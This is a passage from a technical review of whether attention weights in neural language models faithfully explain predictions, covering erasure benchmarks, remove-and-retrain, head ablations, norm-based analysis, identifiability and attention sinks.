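| Movie reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (language inference) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

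Attention did clearly better than random scores on movie reviews, but hardly better on FEVER. Whether attention or gradients looks more faithful depends on the metric: gradients had higher comprehensiveness on all five datasets, while attention had better sufficiency on four. LIME scored best throughout, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because LIME derives its scores from how the model's output changes when the text is altered, and the test measures the same kind of change.

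### Retraining after removal

A text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's prediction may collapse because the input is unfamiliar rather than because those particular words are gone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this problem can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet picture with a constant value, and the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original classifier could not use it. A random ranking of pixels, made without any information about the model, had produced a very steep deletion curve.

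Their remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images, trained five new classifiers from scratch, and averaged their accuracy. They repeated this with several different amounts of pixels replaced. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. Plain gradients and integrated gradients failed this test, but two methods passed it by combining the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.

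Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example had 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depended only on whether $z$ was positive. Only four entries of $a$ were nonzero, so only four features contained information about the label. Both $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ were random noise. They fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one. With retraining, it did not fall until the twelve uninformative features had gone.

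Given the formula, this result can be read another way. The noise $\eta$ enters all 16 features, so the linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The fitted model would then depend on the uninformative features, and the early fall in accuracy would correctly reflect that dependence. ROAR measures how much information about the label only the removed features held. Faithfulness concerns how a particular trained model used its input, which can be different.

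Even in ordinary data, a retrained model can rely on different features from the original. If a classifier relies on "dull" and a researcher removes that word from every review, a new classifier can learn to rely on "poor" and do just as well. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one and that accuracy may not drop until all copies of some redundant information are gone. They argue that a sharp drop is still good evidence that the removed features were informative to the original model. That seems reasonable, but it makes ROAR more useful for confirming that a ranking is good than for showing that it is bad. The shape of the removed region can also give away the label, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry an attribution map is. Retraining a large language model for every attribution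 method would also take far too much compute.

Most studies of text instead keep the original model and vary how they remove words. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averaged its results over three methods: deleting the word, replacing it with a mask token, and setting the attention to it to zero. Averaging makes a result less dependent on one kind of artificial input, but all three kinds may still be unfamiliar to the model.

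### The sign of an effect

A word can influence a prediction by making it less likely. In a review that praises the service but calls the food "horrible garbage", the praise makes a negative rating less likely. Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of them shades the praise and the criticism in the same colour.

Liu and colleagues designed a test for this. It takes the feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it, and records the change in the probability of the predicted class:

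$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*).$$

A violation occurs when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For attention weights, this means the model became more confident after losing the word or image region with the most attention. Liu and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets, using recurrent and convolutional classifiers and models that answer questions about images. Two of the question-answering models were transformers. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention weights and for three products of the weight $\alpha$ with its gradient $\nabla\alpha$.

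| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| $\alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla\alpha)$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| $\alpha \cdot \lvert\nabla\alpha\rvert$ | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| $\alpha \cdot \nabla\alpha$ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an attribution must be able to indicate the direction of an effect. The table supports this only in part. The product with the absolute gradient can't indicate direction either, because it is never negative, yet it reduced violations at least as much as the sign alone. It must have done so by ranking a different feature first, one more likely to support the prediction. Raw attention therefore has two faults on this test, because it lacks a sign and is poor at identifying the most important feature.

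Erasure scores did not reveal the problem. For two of the image models, raw attention had violations in about 40% of cases but matched or outperformed attention times gradient on sufficiency. Erasure scores average over many words, which can hide an error in the top word.

The violation test counts a change of 0.001 in the wrong direction the same as a change of 0.4, so a model that is insensitive to single words can produce many violations that hardly matter. Part of the success of $\alpha \cdot \nabla\alpha$ is also built into the test, because this product is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the attention weight to zero, which is one of the three methods of removal. Finally, the result counts against attention only if readers take dark shading to mean "this word supports the prediction". Many do, but the result matters less to someone who only wants to know which words had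 any influence.

Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness violations increased with the number of layers for almost all attribution methods. This agrees with Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary results on deeper encoders, and it suggests that results from shallow classifiers may not hold for large transformers.

### Agreement with other methods

Jain and Wallace took weak correlations between attention and gradients as evidence against attention. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the other methods agree with one another. They computed Kendall's $\tau$ between attention and five attribution methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (also gradient-based), and two approximations of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. They used DistilBERT, a small transformer, and an LSTM classifier like Jain and Wallace's.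 For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per token.

On DistilBERT, attention correlated weakly with every other method, with average $\tau$ between 0.05 and 0.27. But the other methods correlated just as weakly with one another, except when one method was built on the other. Even the two approximations of SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity, had an average $\tau$ between 0.04 and 0.18. If low agreement proves a method unfaithful, then nearly all of these methods are unfaithful.

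Neely and colleagues also argue that heat maps that look alike can have uncorrelated rankings, because unimportant words add noise that Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. In one film review, almost all methods highlighted "technically", but the average $\tau$ was 0.01. They also question whether there is a single correct ranking for other methods to match. If two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should rank higher.

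These arguments are convincing for transformers but less so for the LSTM on single texts. On IMDB, the five attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.56 or more, while attention correlated with each of them at only 0.20 to 0.25. Attention was the outlier in that model, which is of the type Jain and Wallace had worked with. The other methods could agree and still be wrong, but a researcher who trusts any of them has a reason to doubt attention there.

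Neely and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several methods and have people check whether the results match their intuitions about the task. This can help practitioners choose a useful display, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it tests plausibility and cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

### Agreement with people

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, give an example of plausible attention that failed a test of faithfulness. Their LSTM classifier predicted how one person or group in a sentence felt about another person or thing. They trained its attention to match the words annotators had marked as evidence. This raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, a collection of news texts with annotated opinions.

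Crowd workers then made about 700 comparisons between attention maps from the trained and untrained versions. They found the trained attention sensible in 93.3% of cases and the untrained attention sensible in 87.9%. They preferred the trained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained version in 18.0%, and the rest were ties.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and defined the most influential word as the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words they had to check, starting from the highest attention weight, before they found it. On MPQA, with trained attention, this took 16.98 words on average. The words ranked above the influential one held 0.688 of the total attention, compared with about half for random attention. Trained attention, which people preferred, was therefore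 a worse guide to the influential word than chance.

The same training worked well on another dataset, which contains sentences about whether one thing is good or bad for another. For correct predictions, the number of words to check fell from 8.46 to 2.02. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the results differed from those on MPQA because of the annotations. People had usually marked one or two words in this dataset, whereas the marked passages in MPQA were long and contained words that weren't needed for the prediction. Long passages also make the test less certain, since removing one word at a time may miss a model's dependence on several words that support each other.

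ERASER contains a more extreme example, from a dataset of articles about medical trials. Attention matched the human annotations far better than gradients did, scoring 0.506 against 0.016 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than that of random scores, while gradients reached 0.046. The classifier was not very accurate on this task, so the example is weak evidence on its own.

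### Planted answers and component benchmarks

One way to avoid these arguments is to build a task for which the correct attribution is known. To test attribution methods for networks that classify graphs, Rex Ying and colleagues generated random graphs, planted small patterns that determined the label, and checked whether a method found them. A method that misses an obvious planted pattern is hard to defend. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that success on such data may not carry over to real data. The difficulty with Hooker and colleagues' artificial features also applies here. The designer knows what determines the label, but the trained model may use something correlated with it instead, and an attribution that correctly identified this would be marked wrong.

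Researchers can also test whether an attribution method gives a negative result when it should. Julius Adebayo and colleagues gave image classifiers random weights or trained them on random labels, then checked whether the attribution maps changed. According to Chaszczewicz, only two of the tested methods fully passed. The others produced a sensible outline of a digit even when the classifier had learned nothing useful about digits. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld later objected that a failure may be specific to the task, because some combinations of network and image produce sensible-looking outlines whatever the weights are.

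*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for components inside language models, with four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, the sets of components and connections that matter most for a task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes the scoring. Entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or an importance score for each component, and they are scored on the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. In research on circuits, faithfulness usually means how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The curve therefore resembles sufficiency, but for heads and neurons instead of words.

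Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods on this track either used attribution to estimate the effects of components or directly optimised which components to keep. In the competition, it also helped to combine several methods and to filter out components with unstable contributions. These methods estimate or optimise what the test measures, much as LIME does in ERASER. That helps if the aim is to predict the results of ablations, but their success doesn't show that ablation is the right standard.

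The benchmark's other track concerns concepts, such as an intermediate value that the model computes and stores in a hidden vector. A supervised method performed best on this track. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split hidden vectors into more interpretable features, did no better than the vector's individual dimensions. This result is a reason not to assume that features that are easier for people to describe are also better units for causal analysis.

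### Removing attention heads

In an ablation, the researcher removes a component of the model and records what happens. This seems safer than the tests above, but a simple error can leave the intended component in place. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while checking an existing program.

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head $h$ in a layer computes a vector $z_h$ with 64 numbers, and the layer joins these into one vector of 768 numbers. It then multiplies the joined vector by an output matrix, so the layer's output is

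$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h} z_h ,$$

where $W_O^h$ is the part of the matrix that applies to head $h$. Before the multiplication, the first 64 numbers belong to the first head. After it, every one of the 768 numbers is a mixture of all the heads. The program set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication. This removed a small part of every head's contribution and left most of the targeted head's contribution in place. The correct procedure sets $z_h$ to zero before the multiplication.

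Huang applied both procedures to a copying task. The model read four common words and then the first three again, so the correct next token was the fourth word. For each head, Huang measured how much ablating it lowered the log-probability of that word. The effects from the two procedures were almost uncorrelated across the 144 heads ($r = 0.057$), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

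The finding is not evidence against ablation as a method, because the faulty procedure was not a single-head ablation. Huang found the mistake in one program, so it is unclear how common it is. But it matters for any comparison between attention and causal influence, because if a researcher used the faulty effects as the standard, even a perfect measure of head importance would have almost no correlation with them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the measure was bad.

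Huang also shows that accuracy can be too coarse a measure. GPT-2 small solved none of the addition problems in a second task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answer. In both cases, log-probability can change even when accuracy does not.

The study's controls are worth copying. Huang chose the five most important heads on one half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, so its probability fell by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

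It is less clear whether these heads do anything specific to copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. Removing them also hurt the addition task, and the difference between the two tasks was not reliably larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$, and 0.274 in a larger repetition). Huang therefore claims only that the heads have a repeatable effect, not that they carry out the copying. These were all zero ablations, and Huang notes that mean or resample ablation would be a natural further check.

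### When later layers compensate

Even a correct ablation can understate what a component did, because later layers respond to the change. McGrath and colleagues showed how common this is by comparing direct and total effects, and three mechanisms can cause it.

The simplest form of compensation is the rescaling before the unembedding. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the residual stream in the direction of the correct token, and other components add 4 in a perpendicular direction. The total is $(6, 4)$, which has length 7.21. If the model divides by the length, the score for the correct token is $6/7.21 = 0.83$. Removing one head leaves $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the score is 0.60. If the model had still divided by 7.21, the score would have been 0.42. Rescaling alone therefore makes up almost half the loss, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

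A later layer may also subtract part of what the head adds. Removing the head stops that subtraction too, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect. In this case the small total effect is correct, because the head's net contribution was small.

In the remaining case, a backup head is inactive while the main head works and takes over when the main head is ablated. The ablation therefore has little effect, even though the main head produced the answer in the original run. This is the same problem as with "dull" and "poor", except that the backup is inside the model. McGrath and colleagues observed attention layers that compensated for the loss of another attention layer, and late feed-forward layers that lowered the score of the leading token.

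If ablating a component with a high attention weight or feed-forward coefficient has little effect, the score may be wrong, or the model may have compensated. Measuring the direct effect as well, or removing an attention head together with its suspected backup, can help to tell these explanations apart. A large effect is easier to interpret, provided that controls rule out general damage to the model.

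### Degrees of faithfulness and the choice of intervention

Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They proposed judging interpretations by their degree of faithfulness instead, but left open how to measure it.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that can accommodate degrees. It applies to an attribution method together with a given model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and it has two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention closely enough:

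$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi ,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in a logit and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change that the attribution implies. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions create. Deleting words from the input of an ordinary language model usually fails this condition. Madsen and colleagues instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so a masked word is a familiar input to it. Like ROAR, this deals with the strangeness of altered inputs, but it doesn't require a new model for each test.

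The definition suits the model that Madsen and colleagues built, and few existing language models would satisfy it. It is still useful for other models, because researchers who use it must specify which interventions an attribution should predict. Leave-one-out scores perfectly predict the effect of removing a single word, since that is how they are computed, but they can fail badly for pairs. In the example review, removing "dull" or "poor" alone lowers the probability by 0.02, so adding the scores predicts a fall of 0.04 when both are removed, but the actual fall is 0.40. Validity does not solve this problem, because two words can be redundant even if the model has seen many masked texts.

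An attention weight of 0.4 or a feed-forward coefficient of 5 does not imply any particular change in a logit, so a researcher must supply the other factors that determine the change before testing whether the weight or coefficient agrees with it.

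## What a single attention weight leaves out

An attention weight multiplies the vector $W_O v_j$, so its effect depends on that vector's length and direction. The weights add up to one, so a token whose key matches the query well reduces the weight on every other token. A heat map of the weights shows neither the vectors nor this reduction.

### Three tokens in one head

Suppose a head at the last position of a text attends to three tokens, and we want to know how each affects the logit of a candidate next word. We measure along the direction in the residual stream that raises this logit, in units chosen so that one unit raises the logit by one. A vector's contribution to the logit is then its projection onto this direction, which is its length times the cosine of the angle between the two.

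| Token | Weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Weight × length | Cosine | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Second | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −0.40 |

The contributions sum to 0.235. A heat map would give most of the credit to the first token, but its vector is so short that it adds only 0.035. Multiplying weight by length correctly ranks this token last. The product still can't show that the third token lowers the logit, because that depends on the direction of its vector. Liu and colleagues' violation test penalised attention weights for also lacking a sign.

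If we remove the first token and leave the other two weights as they are, the head's output is $0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$, a fall of 0.035. If we instead renormalise the remaining weights, rescaling them to sum to one, they become 0.667 and 0.333, and the output is $0.667 \times 3.0 - 0.333 \times 4.0 = 0.667$. Removing the token this way nearly triples the output, even though the token's contribution was small and positive.

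Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. Setting the token's value vector to zero leaves the weights alone and measures what the vector added. Hiding the token from the head makes the softmax share out its 0.70 among the others, so the result also includes what the token did through its key. Writing $c_1$ for the token's projection and $r$ for the output that the other tokens would give without it, we can separate these two routes:

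$$o = a_1 c_1 + (1 - a_1)\, r = 0.70 \times 0.05 + 0.30 \times 0.667 = 0.235 .$$

The first token adds almost nothing, but it holds the contribution of the other tokens down to 30% of what it would otherwise be.

Small changes to the key have a similar effect. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(c_j - o).$$

For the first token this is $0.70 \times (0.05 - 0.235) = -0.13$. A slightly better match between its key and the query would therefore lower the logit, even though the token's own contribution is positive. A token has no influence of this kind when its projection equals the head's output.

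### Length and direction in trained models

How much these factors matter depends on how much the vectors vary. To measure this, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT. Across its 144 heads, they compared the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length, or norm, $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$. They called the use of this length norm-based analysis.

In an average head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths before weighting was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The correction is therefore modest for most tokens, and much smaller than in the example above, but it is large for a few kinds of token. BERT's input begins with a special classification token and has a separator token after each passage. An earlier study by Kevin Clark and colleagues found that these two tokens, along with periods and commas, receive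 remarkably large weights. Measured by weighted length, they generally contributed little.

This is because high weights tended to fall on short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for periods and commas. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so length neither offset nor reinforced the weight. In BERT, an attention heat map is therefore most misleading at some of the positions with the highest weights.

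Norm-based analysis also showed that common words contribute less because their vectors are shorter, a difference that attention weights hardly reflect. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation fell to 0.69 for vector length and rose to 0.28 for attention weight.

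Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which source word corresponds to which translated word. Earlier studies had found attention weights noisy for this purpose, and the lengths of the weighted vectors gave more accurate alignments than the weights alone. This supports including the vector, but accuracy was measured against alignments made by people, so the result is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

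Length is still an incomplete measure of influence. A long vector at right angles to the logit direction does not change the logit, and two long vectors can cancel. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) took direction into account for whole heads rather than single tokens. They studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. Their score multiplies the projection of a head's output on the logit direction by two measures of how much the head and its layer contribute to the residual stream.

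To test the combined score, they ablated the six heads it ranked highest and compared the drop in F1 with that from two simpler rankings. For heads selected on correctly detected attacks, F1 fell by 0.014 with the combined score, 0.009 with the projection alone and 0.007 with the contribution measure alone. For heads selected on correctly classified harmless prompts, it fell by 0.015 with the projection alone and by 0.009 with each of the others. The results therefore don't show that the combined score is better. Combining the measures is also questionable, because a projection already includes the length of the vector, and multiplying it by another measure of size counts size twice.

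All of these effects are small, which Bouger and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the network. They also note that projecting an earlier layer's output directly onto the logit direction is imprecise, because representations change between that layer and the last.

### Different weights with the same output

A heat map also doesn't show that different attention weights can produce the same output. In the example, the output would still be 0.235 if the head put weights of 0.605 and 0.395 on the second and third tokens and practically none on the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point about classifiers that reduce a text to a single number.

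Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this can happen even when we consider the head's full output vector. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $W_O v_j$ for a text of $n$ tokens, and let $a$ be the row of weights at one position. The head's output there is $aT$. If some other row $\tilde a$ satisfies $\tilde a T = 0$, then

$$(a + \tilde a)\,T = aT ,$$

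and the two sets of weights are indistinguishable from the output.

Such rows must exist in a long text. Each value vector has only $d_v$ numbers (the head dimension, 64 in BERT), so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, and the possible $\tilde a$ form a space of at least $n - d_v$ dimensions. The new weights must also sum to one, which removes one more dimension. They must not be negative, but softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change keeps them positive. When a text has more than $d_v + 1$ tokens, infinitely many sets of valid attention weights generally give exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues conclude that explanations based on attention may be unwarranted when the weights are not unique in this sense.

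That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. An analyst with access to the model can read the weights directly and doesn't have to infer them from the output. The individual contributions $a_j W_O v_j$ also differ between two sets of weights even when their sums agree, just as 3 + 1 and 2 + 2 both equal 4. The proof does establish that some differences between heat maps have no effect, because moving weight along one of the directions $\tilde a$ changes the heat map but not what later layers receive from the head.

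Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output by subtracting from $a$ its projection onto the space of all rows that $T$ maps to zero. They computed it for BERT on Wikipedia text of up to 128 tokens. Effective and raw attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. In effective attention, the peak on separators in the middle layers disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation between layers 10 and 12.

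These findings agree with norm-based analysis, but effective attention has a drawback that vector length doesn't, because it removes only what has exactly no effect. In a text of 50 tokens with no exact redundancy, a separator whose vector is tiny but not zero keeps its full effective weight. Effective weights can also be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticizes these properties and defines a different projection, efficient attention, that is unique and remains a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues thought the negative values might be informative, which is reasonable for attribution because contributions need not behave like probabilities.

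Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raised the more basic objection that the proof covers only how a head combines vectors, not how it computes the weights. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries and keys of length $d_k$, so the matrix of scores before the softmax has a rank of at most $d_k$. Such a matrix might be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected to adversarial weights that no model would compute, but this objection is milder because it requires only that queries and keys of the right size could produce the alternative.

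This makes attention weights closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, but not fully unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that alternatives still exist for the raw scores, and find that whether they exist after the softmax depends heavily on the key length $d_k$. They suggest either shortening the keys, which leaves less room for alternatives, or making the value vectors as long as the token embeddings. The second change makes the weights unique for texts with no more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, which was 512 in the original transformer. On ten text classification datasets, the modified models did about as well as the standard one.

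Neither change makes attention a good measure of contribution, because a head with unique weights can still give a weight of 0.70 to a token whose vector is close to zero.

### Why heads attend to tokens that add little

BERT's separators are an early example of what researchers now call attention sinks. In language models that read from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker that shows where the text begins and has no meaning of its own. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, cite a finding that in Llama and similar models the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. They stress that a token is a sink only if it gets a high weight and contributes little relative to that weight.

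A common explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. If a head usually attends from a verb to its subject, for example, the text so far may have no subject. Spreading the weights evenly would then add an average of irrelevant vectors to the residual stream, whereas putting nearly all the weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing. Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to separators in BERT is such a "no-op", an operation that does nothing, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector length support this.

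Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head which concentrates on one position and still outputs almost nothing must have a small vector there. Suppose that a position $s$ receives a weight of at least $1 - \epsilon$, that the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Here $v_s$ is the sink's vector measured in the same space as the output. Then

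$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the sink's contribution $a_s v_s$ equals the head's output minus the contributions of the other tokens. Those tokens share a weight of at most $\epsilon$, so their combined contribution has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, which is too short to cancel a large vector at the sink. For example, if the sink has a weight of 0.98, the output has length at most 0.1, and the longest vector has length 5, then the sink's vector has length at most about 0.204.

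The lemma assumes that the head outputs almost nothing, so it can't establish that sinks in real models are no-ops. The lengths of the sinks' value vectors are better evidence. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's value vector was close to zero in several language models with ordinary attention, while later tokens had much longer ones.

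Changes to the architecture provide further support. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have a learned number $b$ for each head that enters only the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

The weights on tokens can now add up to less than one, and the rest goes to an outlet with no vector. Fu and colleagues report that the first token then stops acting as a sink, as one would expect if the sink had served as an outlet. But DeepSeek-V4 has a similar outlet, and its first token can still receive substantial attention. In models with gated attention, such as Qwen3-Next, a head instead multiplies its output by a separate number between 0 and 1. The attention weight doesn't include this number, so a token with a weight of 0.4 contributes much less to the output when the number is close to 0.

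### Sinks that do pass something on

Fesser and colleagues argue that sinks with vectors of ordinary length can serve as broadcasters, which add the same vector at many positions. They demonstrated both mechanisms by training small models on artificial tasks. When a head had to output zero for some random inputs and copy others, it developed a sink with a vector close to zero. When a model had to add a transformed copy of one token to every position, it developed a sink with a vector about as long as the others. Both heat maps showed a single dark column.

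Fesser and colleagues also found both types of sink in large image models. In one, DINOv2, many sinks in early and middle layers had vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while a group in deeper layers had vectors of normal length and added nearly the same update everywhere. To check whether the difference mattered, they set the vectors of detected sinks to zero. This changed the model's final representations little for the first type and substantially for the second.

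Replacing a broadcasting sink's vector with one from the same head on another image did much less damage than replacing it with the vector of an ordinary position. The sink therefore adds largely the same vector for every image, like a constant added whenever the head attends to it. This roughly matches implicit attention bias, one of the rival theories that Su and colleagues list. Another, outlier circuits, traces sinks to extreme values inside the network and is more about how sinks arise than about what they pass on.

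The evidence of this second type is weaker for language models. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer was false from the highest average attention weights in each head. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which can dominate a head's output. The token with the highest average weight was nearly always in the prompt, and usually the first token, but lower-ranked sinks often lay in the generated answer. Binkowski and colleagues say that their result is a correlation and that only interventions could show whether these sinks have any causal effect.

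A token's text doesn't reliably indicate its type either. Fu and colleagues cite work in which punctuation marks attract attention locally but also gather information from the words before them. They suggest looking for a high weight together with a short value vector, which is in effect what norm-based analysis does. Federico Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks keep a model from mixing information across tokens too much. This is compatible with the no-op theory and would explain why it is useful for a head to add little.

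### Removing the first token

A model can depend on the first token even if that token adds almost nothing. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Barbero and colleagues that models trained with a beginning-of-text token got substantially worse when it was missing.

The three-token example suggests why. Fu and colleagues describe the factor $1 - a_1$ as a gate on the rest of the text, and derive it for every head in which the first token's vector is close to zero. The gate equals

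$$1 - a_1 = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j > 1} e^{s_j} - s_1\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate closes when the first token's score is well above the combined score of the others. Suppose the weights in the example were 0.98, 0.0133 and 0.0067. The output would be about 0.06, because the first token holds the others down to 2% of their full contribution. Without the first token, the same head would output 0.667.

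Fesser and colleagues tested both routes separately in their image models. For sinks with short vectors, zeroing the vector changed little, but removing attention to the sink disrupted the models much more. This is strong evidence that such a sink's influence runs mainly through its key. A method that scores only $a_j W_O v_j$ would miss this influence, as would a gradient with respect to one attention weight that holds the other weights fixed.

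Fu and colleagues ran only the vector half of this test on language models. They set the first token's value vector to zero, left its key unchanged, and measured the average score on nine benchmarks. The vector seems dispensable in strong sink heads, because the average hardly changed when they zeroed it only in heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.75. The score went from 70.36 to 70.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.91 to 67.09 for Qwen3-14B.

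Zeroing the vector in all heads lowered the average to 64.10 for the smaller model and 65.90 for the larger. The paper calls this drop negligible, which is hard to accept for Qwen3-8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 75.42 to 50.27, although its score on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K stayed at about 87.6. The attention weight can therefore mislead, because the first token's vector was dispensable in the heads that attend to it most but evidently matters in some of the heads that attend to it less.

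### Removing heads that attend to the first token

A high weight on the first token is a poor measure of what that token contributes, but it may help identify heads that the model doesn't need. A head that puts 98% of its attention on a near-zero vector probably has a small output. Sok and colleagues tested whether models need such heads, using Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They gave each head a sink score, which is the average weight that the first token receives from all positions, then removed one head at a time and measured accuracy on MMLU.

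Removing a head with a high sink score left accuracy close to its original level in all three models. The effect of removing low-scoring heads varied more, and removing some of them lowered accuracy. This was clearest in Gemma-3-4B, which has 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,152 in Qwen3-4B. Sok and colleagues suggest that a model with fewer heads has less redundancy.

The score was most reliable in deeper layers, where high scores were common and removing a head barely lowered accuracy on average. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing heads with raised scores sometimes lowered accuracy, so a high score in an early layer doesn't always mean that a head is unimportant. Early heads in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B had low scores, but removing them also made little difference, so a low score doesn't show that a head matters.

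These results are consistent with the harm caused by removing the first token. Removing a strong sink head takes away an output that was already close to zero, whereas removing the token makes every such head spread its attention over the rest of the text. In the example with a weight of 0.98, removing the head changes the logit by 0.06, while removing the token changes it by 0.60.

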